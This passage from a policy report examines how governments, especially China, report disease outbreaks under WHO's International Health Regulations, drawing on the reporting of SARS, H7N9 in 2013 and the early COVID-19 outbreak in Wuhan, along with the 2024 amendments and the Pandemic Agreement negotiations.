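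The researchers then repeated the comparison with other years as the dividing line. The gain in discovery was largest when they used 2005, two years before the rules took effect. Some governments may have started preparing as soon as they adopted the text, but reforms prompted by SARS and the spread of the internet would explain the timing at least as well.

In the same data, the least democratic quarter of cases, which includes China, had a median time of 10 days to discovery and 32.5 days to public communication. In the most democratic quarter, the medians were 17 and 23 days. Undemocratic governments may therefore find outbreaks sooner but take longer to announce them. This evidence is suggestive at most, because Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across political systems and the gap between two medians is a crude measure.

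Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, compared how quickly governments and unofficial sources, such as news outlets or private individuals, announced outbreaks. When a government announced first, the median time from the start of the outbreak to the announcement fell from 39.5 days before SARS to 29 days after. When an unofficial source announced first, the median fell from 29 days to 21.5. Both medians fell by about a quarter, which again suggests that news was simply travelling faster, although the trend for unofficial sources was not statistically significant.

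Unofficial sources were the first to report 39% of the outbreaks. This is a good argument for Article 9, which lets WHO consider reports from unofficial sources. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, a study of 322 reports from 2003 to July 2009, found that ProMED-mail reported outbreaks an average of about four days before WHO, and up to 54 days before.

All of these studies measure the timing of public announcements. Governments notify WHO confidentially, so the studies cannot show whether they do so within the 24-hour limit. The studies also miss any outbreak that a government hid permanently.

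### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024, after COVID-19. WHO (2024) notified governments of the changes on 19 September that year, and they came into force 12 months later. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces them. Annex 2 of the Regulations now expressly lists clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause among the events that must go through the test. The general wording already covered such clusters, so the change mainly makes it harder for a government to justify not applying the test to them.

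Two other changes replace "may" with "should". Governments should now consult WHO in a timely manner about unclear events, and WHO should share information with other countries when a government refuses its help and the risk is large enough. The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. A new committee of member states will oversee implementation, but its terms describe it as "non-punitive". The amendments did not add inspections or a duty to share sequences.

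A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, covers the sharing of samples and sequences. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO calls it legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that governments cannot put it into effect until they agree on an annex about access to pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their sequences, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them.

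The dispute is over which side of this exchange comes first. African countries insist that access and benefits are inseparable. They have proposed a system in which samples and data stay with the country or region that supplied them, and manufacturers must sign contracts before using them. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, argued that countries will share quickly once they can see what they get back. On this view, a country that releases a genome sequence unconditionally gives up its leverage. A government can therefore have reasons to withhold data that are unrelated to hiding an outbreak.

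In September 2026 negotiators still disagreed about what a country must do when it detects a pathogen and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs them, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Member states now aim to finish by the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027*, 2026).

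The United States wanted the 48-hour deadline in Article 6, but it rejected the finished amendments in July 2025, so they do not apply to it. It left WHO in January 2026. Countries outside WHO can take part in the Regulations, but the Regulations do not specify the status of a member that leaves. WHO must pass on warnings only to parties to the Regulations. If the United States is no longer a party, it has no clear right to hear from WHO about a Chinese outbreak and would depend more on direct contact with Beijing, as it would in an AI incident.

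### Why governments report at all

A government that reports an outbreak can expect other countries to restrict travel and trade, often by more than the danger warrants. Fidler says governments typically broke the old rules because they feared this economic damage and worried about their reputation. Article 43 of the 2005 text is meant to reduce the damage. It bars other countries from restricting traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. A country that turns away or holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours generally has to give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. But WHO can only ask that country to reconsider, so a government that reports honestly has no assurance that others will comply.

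A simple calculation shows what the Regulations can and cannot change. Suppose announcing an outbreak would cost a country *L* in lost trade and travel. If the country hides the outbreak, the news may still come out, with probability *p*. The country then loses *L* plus a further *R*, because its credibility is damaged and the epidemic has had longer to grow. Hiding has the lower expected cost when *p*(*L* + *R*) is less than *L*, that is, when *p* is below *L*/(*L* + *R*). If *L* and *R* are both $10 billion, hiding pays when the chance of exposure is below one half. If other countries restricted trade and travel less, and *L* fell to $5 billion, hiding would pay only when that chance was below one third.

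Article 9 raises *p*, because WHO can act on leaks, and Article 43 is meant to lower *L*. But the Regulations add no penalty to *R*. Early in an outbreak, when notice would be most useful, *p* may also look small, because most clusters of illness fade away before anyone abroad hears of them.

Many governments report outbreaks anyway. Fidler points out that most countries cooperated with WHO before any treaty required it, and that nearly every place SARS reached was open about its cases, with China the main exception. They wanted help with diagnosis and control, and they presumably expected warnings from others in return. The law probably matters most when a government is divided, because a health ministry that wants to report can tell the rest of the government that the law requires it.

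The calculation also treats a country as a single decision-maker. When a local official hides an outbreak to protect a career, as happened during SARS, other people bear most of the damage to the country's credibility. The Regulations bind the national government but not the local official. Whether national officials learn of an outbreak depends on how each country organises its internal reporting.

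## Chinese reporting reforms and the H7N9 outbreak of 2013

China rewrote its internal reporting rules within three weeks of dismissing its health minister over SARS. Premier Wen Jiabao signed the State Council's *Regulation on Responses to Public Health Emergencies* (2003) on 9 May, while the epidemic continued. By 2007, China had also revised its infectious disease law, set up an online reporting network and passed a general emergency law. The reformed system had its best result in 2013, when China told WHO about a new bird flu, H7N9, two days after its national laboratory identified the virus.

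### Nine hours to Beijing

The 2003 regulation covers any sudden event that may seriously harm public health, including illness of unknown cause in a group of people. This closed the loophole for unlisted diseases, which health officials had cited at least twice in 2003 to defend their silence about SARS. Hospitals now have two hours to report a suspected case, and each local office above them has two hours to pass the report on. The provincial government then has one hour to inform the health ministry. According to Liu, a report may lawfully take at most nine hours after discovery to reach the State Council.

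A county health department may also report directly to the central government. Liu thought this "fast track" almost unusable, because the county government appoints the department's staff and local officials can lose their jobs over an epidemic. The regulation gives individuals a right to report outbreaks and provides for a reward, but it sets no penalty for officials who retaliate. Officials who conceal an outbreak face demotion or dismissal, and up to three years in prison if the disease spreads as a result. China's top court and prosecutors exempted concealment that took place before 20 April 2003, so neither the dismissed minister nor Beijing's mayor faced a criminal investigation.

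Liu objected mainly that China already had reporting deadlines and officials had ignored them. Rules from 1991 gave city doctors six hours to report the most dangerous diseases and 12 hours to report the next class. They also told local health departments to report previously unknown diseases promptly. The revised law of August 2004 grew from 41 articles to 80. It added avian flu to its list of diseases and stressed that governments should inform neighbouring regions, but it set no time limits of its own. Liu doubted that provinces would cooperate, because some did not even enforce each other's court judgments. He expected the new statutes to achieve little as long as superiors judged local officials mainly by economic growth.

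### The direct reporting system

The direct reporting system was a bigger change than the statutes because it removed most of the offices that could hold up a report. Until the mid-1980s, counties sent monthly case totals that took 30 to 40 days to reach the ministry, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Some areas then began using computers, but the figures still had to pass through every level of the hierarchy until the end of 2003.

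The new system started in early 2004 (accounts give both 1 January and 1 April), and hospitals use it to enter each case online. *Beyond pilotitis*, a study of digital health projects, describes a target of reporting 37 notifiable diseases within 24 hours of diagnosis. *Epidemiology of Imported Infectious Diseases, China, 2005–2016* explains that disease control centres check the entries and that centres at every level can download them. The national centre can therefore see a case without waiting for a city or province to forward it.

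The network cost 730 million yuan, of which local governments paid about two-thirds, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. *Early Warning of Infectious Diseases in Hospitals* says that the network made reporting ten times faster and that by the end of 2006 it reached every disease control centre, 95% of medical institutions at county level and above, and 70% of rural health centres.

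That is a large improvement, but mainly for diseases that doctors can name. A faster network does not help a doctor recognise a new disease, and somebody still has to enter the case, which is the step that failed in Wuhan in 2019.

### Who could announce an outbreak

The central government kept its authority to announce outbreaks. Under Article 25 of the 2003 regulation, it informs the public and may authorise a province to do so. Announcements must be prompt, accurate and comprehensive. A county hospital has two hours to report an outbreak to higher authorities, but Liu points out that the central government has no deadline for announcing one and faces no penalty for delay.

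Lawmakers discussed letting local governments announce outbreaks themselves. The legal scholar Jacques deLisle set out the arguments in *Atypical Pneumonia and Ambivalent Law and Politics* (2004). Local release would get urgent news out sooner, but the figures would be less reliable, and mayors could still withhold bad news. Central control would make the data consistent but could delay their release. Some reformers also wanted to amend the State Secrets Law so that nobody could go to prison for disclosing accurate health information, but they made little progress. After the epidemic, a senior Guangdong official warned the media there and in Hong Kong that reporting disease information without official confirmation was illegal.

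China did loosen secrecy in one related area in 2005, when the state secrecy bureau and the Ministry of Civil Affairs declassified the death tolls of natural disasters. This was a real concession, but an easier one than openness about epidemics, because the public knows about an earthquake before anyone counts the dead, while the very existence of an epidemic may be secret.

The Emergency Response Law of 2007 set up a common system for managing emergencies. *Appraisal of China's Response* lists its principles, including unified leadership, graded responsibility and "territorial management", which puts local governments in charge of local emergencies. Supporters had hoped that such a law would improve the flow of information. While it was still being planned, DeLisle reported doubts that it would, partly because it might borrow from martial law, which suits riots better than epidemics. Territorial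 management also leaves the first decisions to the officials with the most to lose from bad news.

DeLisle doubted more generally that the openness of April 2003 would last. He thought it might have resulted from the crisis and from rivalry among the leaders, and that the leadership had also drawn the opposite lesson, that its old methods worked. By mid-May 2003, the authorities had arrested more than a hundred people for spreading rumours about SARS. In March 2004, Wen said the government had "reported the facts of the SARS situation exactly as they were".

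Critics whom deLisle cites say harsh penalties could also backfire. An official who is already a week late with a report is certain to be punished for filing it, but may escape punishment by staying silent if the outbreak never comes to light. The incentive to hide an outbreak is even stronger if superiors punish managers simply for having one, as some people expected in 2003.

Early evidence was mixed. When SARS reappeared in Guangdong in January 2004, officials announced suspected as well as confirmed cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*. But they detained and questioned journalists from the newspaper that had first reported the new cases, and international health officials criticised China's secrecy over bird flu that winter.

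### H7N9, February to April 2013

An 87-year-old man surnamed Li and one of his sons fell ill in Shanghai on 19 February 2013. Another son was also in hospital with pneumonia. The H7N9 virus did not seem to make poultry sick, so there were no bird deaths to signal an outbreak, and doctors had to raise the alarm. According to a joint mission of Chinese and foreign experts, clinicians alerted the public health authorities immediately (WHO, 2013).

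The news then stayed in Shanghai for about a month. Wang and Wu (2013) give a timeline in *Authorities deny delay in H7N9 reports*, an article for the state-run *China Daily*. On 26 February, after an expert suggested a new virus, Li's sample went to a local laboratory. Li died on 4 March, and a second laboratory tested the sample. By 7 March people on Weibo, a social media site, were discussing unexplained deaths at the hospital. A 27-year-old man died on 10 March.

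According to WHO's timeline, Shanghai reported three patients with pneumonia of unknown cause to the national health commission on 22 March. The national disease control centre in Beijing received samples from two of them on 24 March and a sample from a woman in neighbouring Anhui province a day later. The centre isolated the virus on 28 March and finished sequencing it on 29 March. On 31 March the commission notified WHO and told the public, and the centre posted the sequences from the two Shanghai patients and the Anhui patient on GISAID, a database for sharing flu sequences.

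The *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Guangdong newspaper, alleged that Shanghai had confirmed H7N9 on 10 March and withheld the result for 12 days. Lu Hongzhou, a senior doctor in the city, replied that Shanghai had identified the virus only on 20 March and that a new virus takes time to confirm. Both accounts fit poorly with WHO's record, in which Shanghai reported pneumonia of unknown cause on 22 March. Shanghai may have had a preliminary result that it did not want to report until Beijing had checked it. That would be ordinary caution, but it would still have delayed disclosure.

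| Delay | H7N9 dates | H7N9 | SARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal delay | 26 February (an expert suspects a new virus) to 22 March | 24 days | About 36 days |
| Notification delay | 22 to 31 March | 9 days | 22 days (18 on Huang's date) |
| Data delay | 29 March (sequence complete) to 31 March | 2 days | 65 to 69 days |

The internal delay would be 31 days if counted from 19 February, when the first patients fell ill. The data delay would be 11 days if Shanghai already had usable data on 20 March, and 21 days if the newspaper was right. Even so, the data came out much faster than in 2003.

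The internal delay improved least, although it was the main target of the reforms. The 2003 regulation required officials to report a group illness of unknown cause to Beijing within nine hours. Three men in one family with severe pneumonia arguably met that description, but reporting them took more than three weeks. Doctors and the local health authorities knew about the cases, so the delay came from testing in Shanghai and possibly from waiting for certainty before telling superiors.

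The nine-day delay in notifying WHO was also longer than necessary. Beijing notified WHO within about two days of identifying the virus, but the International Health Regulations also cover illnesses of unknown cause. By 22 March, two patients had died and standard tests could not identify the virus. On a strict reading, the 72 hours allowed for assessment and notice ran out on 25 March. China could also have consulted WHO in confidence while its laboratory was still trying to identify the virus.

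The joint mission of foreign and Chinese experts nevertheless called the response "excellent" and said it could serve as a model for similar events. Chinese officials co-led the mission and had to agree the final text, so some of this praise was diplomatic. But China did cooperate. It sent test kits to laboratories across the country from 1 April, its test method was on WHO's website by 5 April, and it shared virus samples with foreign laboratories. It also kept reporting cases. According to *From H5N1 to HxNy*, WHO had been notified of 1,564 human cases by September 2017.

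The praise was mostly for what happened after 31 March. The public announcement came 40 days after the first known illnesses, longer than the 32-day median that Kluberg and colleagues found for outbreaks worldwide. The delay is not damning, because a new virus is harder to identify than most of the diseases in their sample, but the announcement was not exceptionally fast.

### Why H7N9 went faster than SARS

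The influenza network probably made the biggest difference. China's National Influenza Centre was a WHO collaborating centre, in regular contact with its counterparts abroad, and the domestic network had 409 laboratories. When Shanghai's tests showed influenza A but could not determine the subtype, the city had an established place to send the sample. *Monitoring Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus through National Influenza-like Illness Surveillance, China* (Xu, Havers and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the network's capacity, reporting that it tested 20,739 specimens from people with flu-like illness in eight weeks and found six with H7N9. However, doctors treating very sick patients found the first cases, not the network.

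Laboratory skill also mattered. The national centre produced a full sequence five days after receiving Shanghai's samples, whereas in 2003 its chief virologist had mistakenly blamed SARS on a bacterium. Anhui's sample also helped, because a matching virus from a second province made it hard to treat the illness as one city's problem.

It also helped that Chinese law had listed avian flu as a reportable disease since 2004, though not H7N9 by name. The International Health Regulations were clearer, because they required countries to report any new human flu subtype. Once the virus had been sequenced, officials had little room to dispute that they had to report it.

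China also had little to lose by announcing H7N9. There were only three confirmed cases, and investigators found no good evidence that the virus spread from person to person, so other countries had little reason to restrict travel. The main cost fell on the poultry trade, and Shanghai closed its live bird markets within a week. A small outbreak is easier to hide, but rumours were already circulating on Weibo. Wang and Wu's newspaper reported that the authorities had detained ten people for spreading rumours about H7N9 online.

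It is harder to judge whether politics affected the timing. As in 2003, the National People's Congress met in March to install a new government. The session ran from 5 to 17 March, and Shanghai's report reached Beijing five days after it closed. This could be a coincidence. The laboratory work explains the date at least as well as political delay does, and no one has produced an order to keep quiet like the one Jiang Yanyong described in 2003. The session had been over for 12 days when the national centre finished sequencing the virus, so officials in Beijing had little to lose by announcing it promptly.

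## The first reports from Wuhan, December 2019 to 20 January 2020

Doctors in Wuhan suspected a new disease in the last week of December 2019. WHO learned of it on 31 December, much sooner than it had learned of SARS or H7N9, but it found out from a leaked document and a city website. China first answered WHO's questions on 3 January. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and this later delay was more damaging.

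### From a hospital ward to WHO

Investigators later worked out that the first officially recorded patient fell ill on 8 December. Doctors probably missed few cases before then. *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, cites tests on 43,850 blood donations collected in Wuhan from September to December 2019, none of which contained antibodies to the virus. These tests could have missed a few dozen infections in a city of 11 million, but probably not a large epidemic.

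On 24 December doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital took a lung sample from a patient who was not responding to treatment. They sent it to Vision Medicals, a private company 500 miles away, which had a partial genetic sequence within 48 hours, according to PBS's *A Timeline of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19*. By 27 December the company had pieced together most of the genome of a new coronavirus that closely resembled SARS, Kang (2020) reported for the Associated Press in *China Confronts COVID-19*. The company shared the data with Wuhan officials and with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a national research body.

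Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a different Wuhan hospital, formed a similar suspicion from examining patients. Zhang's hospital reported cases to the district's disease control centre on 27 December, according to the Chinese government's first white paper on the epidemic, *Fighting Covid-19* (State Council Information Office, 2020). Two days later, the hospital reported seven cases to the provincial and city health commissions, according to *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which is adapted from a book by the political scientist Dali Yang.

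Three of the seven patients belonged to one family, and the timeline lists no known link between them and the Huanan Seafood Market, where many other patients had worked or shopped. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, whose inquiry WHO's member states had requested, seems to describe the same family in its main report, *COVID-19* (2021). In that account, the mother had been to the market but her husband and son had not. Either way, at least two people had caught the disease somewhere else, possibly at home.

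On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, asking them to submit their cases and demanding secrecy. Someone leaked the notices onto social media. George Gao, the director of the national disease control centre, learned of the outbreak there late that evening, even though his agency received the data from the direct reporting system, which China had built so that Beijing would not have to rely on rumour. In the small hours of 31 December the National Health Commission, the successor to the Ministry of Health, arranged to send experts to Wuhan.

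The Independent Panel traced three routes by which WHO found out the same day. A Chinese business site, Finance Sina, published one of the leaked notices in the morning. Disease control officials in Taiwan saw the news and emailed WHO to ask for more information. ProMED, the alert service that had also picked up SARS early, posted a machine translation, which WHO's system for scanning public sources found. In the afternoon the Wuhan commission published a bulletin about 27 cases on its website, where WHO's office in China noticed it.

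China did not formally notify WHO that day. According to a partisan United States report hostile to both China and WHO (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2020), Chinese officials claimed at one stage to have done so, but temporarily withdrew the claim. Both Chinese white papers support the later date, giving 3 January as the day China began regular updates to WHO.

WHO's regional office asked for information on 1 January, and its representative in China repeated the request on 2 January and offered help, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Timeline of Events*. On 3 January Chinese officials briefed WHO on 44 cases, with no deaths. Whether this reply was late depends on which request started the 24-hour limit for answering. Kang treats the 1 January request as the official one, which would make the reply about a day late. The Independent Panel dates the formal request for verification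 to 3 January, which would mean China answered the same day.

### The Annex 2 test on 30 December

The International Health Regulations required China to notify WHO if the answer to any two of four questions was "yes". By the evening of 30 December, officials in Wuhan had enough information to answer them.

| Question | What officials in Wuhan had | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | About 27 patients with pneumonia, some of whom did not respond to standard treatment, and a laboratory result that pointed to a relative of SARS | Probably yes |
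| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An illness of unknown cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A family in which at least two patients had no link to the market, in a big transport hub shortly before the Chinese New Year | Arguable |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | The memory of 2003, when WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong | Probably yes |

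A cautious official might have answered "no" to the first and third questions, because nobody had reported a death, 27 cases is a small number for a large city in winter, and a market that sold live animals suggested that patients were catching the disease from animals. The second answer would still have been a clear "yes", and it is hard to believe that anyone in China's health service expected other countries to ignore another unexplained pneumonia. By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers.

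The duty to report even a single case of SARS did not strictly apply, because the laboratory had found a similar virus, not SARS itself. But the outbreak still had to be reported under the general test. If the 72 hours allowed for assessment and notice began when Gao heard of the outbreak, they ran out late on 2 January. China briefed WHO the next day. Judged by timing alone, China did better than in the H7N9 outbreak, when it gave notice about six days after the same limit.

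The briefing could have included more information. WHO still had no laboratory diagnosis in the second week of January, although Vision Medicals had its result in December and government laboratories had full sequences by 5 January. The National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish the sequences.

### Two weeks without new cases

On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight "rumourmongers" for claiming that SARS or something like it had caused the outbreak. State television reported this nationwide the next day. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, had warned former classmates in a private chat group on 30 December. He misidentified the disease as SARS but was right that it was dangerous. On 3 January the police reprimanded him for spreading "false rumours", according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*.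 He died of COVID-19 on 7 February, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March after investigators from Beijing examined the case.

Many accounts include Li among the eight, though the police had announced those punishments two days before they reprimanded him. The broadcast probably mattered more at the time than his case, which few people knew about. Yang told Kang that the broadcast amounted to the intimidation of an entire profession. No survey of Wuhan's doctors shows how many kept quiet because of it, but doctors and nurses told Chinese media that officials had obstructed staff who tried to report cases.

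The rules for counting cases kept more patients out of the official count than the police did. On 30 December, investigators defined a case as a hospital patient with pneumonia who had been exposed to the Huanan market, or a member of such a patient's family. On 4 January, the city began moving patients to Jinyintan Hospital for treatment, but only those with a link to the market. Others with the same symptoms stayed in general hospitals. Doctors at Zhongnan Hospital had already found a SARS-like coronavirus in a family of three, none of whom had been to the market.

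Later studies that the Independent Panel cites linked only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the market, so a definition that required such a link would have missed between a third and almost half of them. It also distorted the evidence on how the disease spread, because counting only people with a link to the market would always make the market look like the source and would leave out patients infected by a colleague or a stranger.

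The rules for confirming a case were just as strict. A patient had to test positive, and then a laboratory in Beijing had to sequence the sample. On 7 January a 67-year-old man died at Jinyintan Hospital of what doctors suspected was the new virus. The expert panel that reviewed his death agreed only that he had died of pneumonia, because no diagnostic test was available.

The published figures therefore stopped rising. Wuhan announced 59 cases on 5 January. On 11 January it lowered the count to 41, because it now included only laboratory-confirmed cases, and said investigators had found no new infections since 3 January. Internal bulletins that AP obtained show that the national disease control centre registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January, while hundreds of patients were going to hospital in Wuhan and elsewhere.

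Hubei province held its two most important political meetings of the year in the same period. The timing raises the suspicion that officials suppressed cases until the meetings were over, especially after the silence during the National People's Congress in 2003. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since no one has published an order to do so. Changes in testing and diagnosis would also be enough to explain the rise in confirmed cases from 17 January. According to the 2020 white paper, laboratories had only an initial version of a test on 10 January, and Wuhan began to screen all its fever clinic patients on 16 January. The health commission also relaxed the criteria for confirming cases after 14 January.

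### Why the direct reporting system failed

Hospitals could have entered these patients in the direct reporting system, where officials in Beijing would have seen them at once. They mostly did not. The evidence on why is incomplete, but it suggests that the need for local permission mattered more than any fault in the software.

In late December doctors took their suspicions to district disease control centres and health commissions. This was a natural choice, since somebody had to visit the hospital and take samples to identify the illness, but it also gave local officials control of the information. From 30 December the Wuhan commission collected cases itself and told hospitals to keep them secret. Chinese media reports cited by Kang say that staff had to go to their supervisors before they could send information any higher. This requirement in effect restored the offices between hospitals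 and Beijing that the network had removed.

On 9 January the medical affairs department of Zhongnan Hospital did use the system to report two patients with viral pneumonia of unknown cause. According to the Oxford University Press timeline, the software showed that the submission had succeeded, but the two cases then disappeared. It is unclear who removed them. Kang could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

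A report from Shenzhen, a city hundreds of miles from Wuhan, suggests that part of the fault lay in Beijing. On 12 January a team led by Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist at the University of Hong Kong, confirmed the virus in six members of a family of seven. Yuen said he had informed disease control centres at every level, including the national centre in Beijing. The national centre's internal figures did not include the family, and Shenzhen recorded its first confirmed case only on 19 January.

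### The teleconference of 14 January

Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, in a traveller from Wuhan. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. AP obtained a memo about the teleconference, and two other people confirmed its contents. In the memo, Ma calls the situation "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003". The memo also contains a warning that clusters of cases suggested possible human-to-human transmission, and an order to every locality to prepare for a pandemic.

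Preparations started quickly. On 15 January the national disease control centre moved to its highest emergency level without announcing it. The commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions for finding and isolating patients. It told them to act within five hours and marked the instructions "not to be publicly disclosed". Officials in Hubei received orders to check temperatures at transport hubs and reduce large gatherings.

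Officials gave the public a much milder account. On 15 January Li Qun, who ran the disease control centre's emergency office, told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. On the same day the centre put Li Qun in charge of a group preparing its emergency plans. The Wuhan commission published a statement that limited transmission between people could not be ruled out. The National Health Commission gave WHO the same information but did not tell it about the instruction to prepare for a pandemic.

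On the night of 19 January a team of senior experts who had gone to Wuhan concluded that the virus was spreading between people. Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist well known for his work on SARS, announced this on national television on the evening of 20 January and said that 14 medical staff had caught it. Xi Jinping, China's leader, made his first public comments on the outbreak the same day. In the six days since the teleconference, Wuhan had hosted a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and AP estimates that more than 3,000 people had been infected.

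Some public health specialists defend the delay. Ray Yip, who once ran the US CDC's China office, told Kang that officials had done the right things even if they had not said them, and that an alarm on 20 January was not unreasonably late. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that if a government warns too early, people may ignore its next warning. These are fair points about what to tell a frightened public, but they are weaker reasons for not telling WHO and foreign health ministries in confidence, which would not have caused panic in Wuhan.

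### What WHO could not get

WHO praised China's openness throughout January, but recordings of internal meetings obtained by AP show that its staff privately thought otherwise. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, complained that two to three weeks into the outbreak WHO had no breakdown of patients by age, sex or place. It also lacked an epidemic curve, the chart of new cases over time that shows whether an outbreak is growing. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said that Chinese officials were giving WHO information "15 minutes before it appears" on state television. His office received no specifics when it asked for them.

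Such details would have helped to settle the most important question, whether the virus was spreading between people. If people keep falling ill after a market closes, the market cannot be the only source, and if doctors are among the patients, people are infecting each other. WHO experts who visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January heard about a cluster of more than a dozen infected doctors and nurses, but did not receive the "transmission trees" that would have shown who had infected whom.

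The Independent Panel found that China gave WHO a more complete list of case information on 16 January. According to Kang, more detailed patient data did not follow for at least two weeks after 11 January. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, flew to Beijing on 28 January, and his staff had prepared a list of information requests.

Ryan thought that China was supplying the minimum the Regulations required, which left WHO with little leverage. His view was arguably too generous, because Article 6 also calls for laboratory results where possible, and several Chinese laboratories had them. He said nothing similar had happened in the Congo, and recalled that WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania a few months earlier for withholding details of a suspected Ebola outbreak. WHO chose not to rebuke China. Its staff feared losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble.

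The recordings are limited evidence. AP could not hand them over without exposing its sources, so the WHO officials it named declined to answer questions about them. In the recordings, WHO's experts also admired how quickly Chinese scientists had identified the virus, and by the visit of 20 and 21 January Galea found his Chinese counterparts "talking openly and consistently" about transmission between people. These counterparts wanted WHO's help to tell the public without causing panic.

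### China's own account

The Chinese government denies concealing the outbreak. Its 2020 white paper gives a day-by-day chronology, much of which other sources support. According to that chronology, Wuhan published its first bulletin four days after a hospital first reported the disease. Guangdong's first bulletin on SARS, in 2003, came about two months after health workers noticed the disease. China regularly updated WHO, other countries, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan from 3 January, and daily from 11 January.

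The head of China's disease control centre also telephoned his American counterpart on 4 January to describe the new pneumonia, and they spoke again on 8 January. The United States government was therefore in direct contact with the agency handling the outbreak more than two weeks before China confirmed human-to-human transmission. The white paper gives no detail of what the two men said about the virus, so the calls may have added little to the public bulletins.

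The white paper stresses uncertainty in its account of the 14 January teleconference. It says officials warned that they needed more research into how the disease spread and could not rule out further spread. The account agrees with AP's memo on the science, since both describe human-to-human transmission as a possibility, but it leaves out Ma's comparison with SARS and the secrecy of the instructions that followed.

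China's State Council Information Office admits that Wuhan's early case reports were sometimes late, incomplete or wrong, and blames overwhelmed hospitals and unverified deaths at home. These problems were real, but they explain the errors of late January better than those of the first half of the month, when the counting rules excluded patients whom doctors had already examined.

China's State Council Information Office took a harder tone in its second white paper, in 2025. It said that China had shared its information "without reservation" and fully met its duties under the Regulations. It also blamed the United States for wasting the time that China had won for the world and for failing to share information about US human cases of bird flu in late 2024. The secret instructions of 15 January and WHO's unanswered requests contradict the claim of sharing without reservation, but the complaint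 about wasted time is much stronger.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response agreed that other governments wasted time, and called February 2020 a lost month. When WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January, there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, but most governments waited until their own hospitals began to fill. A few acted on the early news. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a companion volume to the panel's report, notes that Thailand activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January, nine days before it confirmed a case.

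### What the Independent Panel concluded

The inquiry's language on China is mild because it aimed to understand events without assigning blame and its members included Zhong Nanshan. It praised Wuhan's clinicians for spotting the clusters and sending samples for testing, but found that information about cases became available too slowly. It had been blunter in an interim report of January 2021, saying that local and national health authorities in China could have applied public health measures "more forcefully", according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

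The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response directed most of its criticism at the International Health Regulations, which it called a "conservative instrument" that held back rapid action. News from Wuhan had reached Geneva in a day through social media and automated searches, while formal verification and confidential exchange took much longer. *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021), a later study by members of the Panel's staff, compared the chronology with the Regulations' articles and found several duties too imprecise.

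The Independent Panel also faulted WHO for waiting for proof of human-to-human transmission. On 14 January WHO tweeted that Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of it. The panel thought WHO could have told governments to assume that any new respiratory virus spreads between people until evidence showed otherwise. China's silence would then have mattered less, but this approach would also produce more false alarms, which would hurt the reporting country.

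### Earlier action and earlier disclosure

In 2020, Shengjie Lai and other epidemiologists estimated how many cases earlier action would have prevented. They simulated the epidemic in China using data on travel between cities, then moved the government's control measures to earlier dates. Wuhan closed its transport links on 23 January. In the simulation, acting a week earlier, around 16 January, cut the number of cases by about two-thirds, and acting two weeks earlier, around 9 January, cut it by 86%. Kang reports the same figures.

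These numbers estimate the effect of imposing travel restrictions, isolation and social distancing in China sooner, though people often quote them as the harm done by secrecy. A government can disclose an outbreak without taking any of these steps, and in February many governments knew about the virus and did little. It can also act without disclosing, as Beijing did after 14 January. The estimates also cover only cases in China, so they do not show whether the virus would have stayed there.

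Earlier disclosure would have worked less directly than the measures in the model. People in Wuhan might have worn masks and cancelled trips, hospitals might have protected their staff, and the few foreign governments that were paying attention might have screened travellers more urgently. Beijing would also have found it hard to close a city of 11 million on 9 January, when the official count was 59 cases and not rising, so honest case figures were probably a precondition for the modelled measures. The 86% is therefore best read as an upper limit on what honest disclosure two weeks earlier could have achieved within China, and the true figure was probably much lower.

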